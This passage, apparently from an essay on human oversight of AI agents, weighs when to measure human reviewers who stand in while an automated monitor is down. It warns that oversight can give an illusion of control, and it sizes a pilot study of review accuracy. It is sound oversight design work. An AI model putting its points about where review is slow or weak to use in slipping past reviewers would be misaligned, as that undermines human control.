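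Testing is a poor use of time if the company can stop its agents until the monitor returns without losing much, or if people can easily undo mistakes. Testing reviewers who have no power to act is also pointless. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. If a reviewer's verdict arrives after the agent's changes have gone live, or if managers routinely overrule it, the company should fix that before it spends 2,000 hours measuring how good the verdicts are.

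A team of two or three people is too small to detect anything less than a collapse from its average score. It would do better to spend the time on unaided practice and pool its results with other teams. A larger team that is unsure can start with a pilot of 50 logs per reviewer, which takes 20 people 167 hours in total at ten minutes a log. The pilot is too short to detect a gradual decline, but if the team catches only 15% of the faults, the company will know it needs another plan for the next outage.
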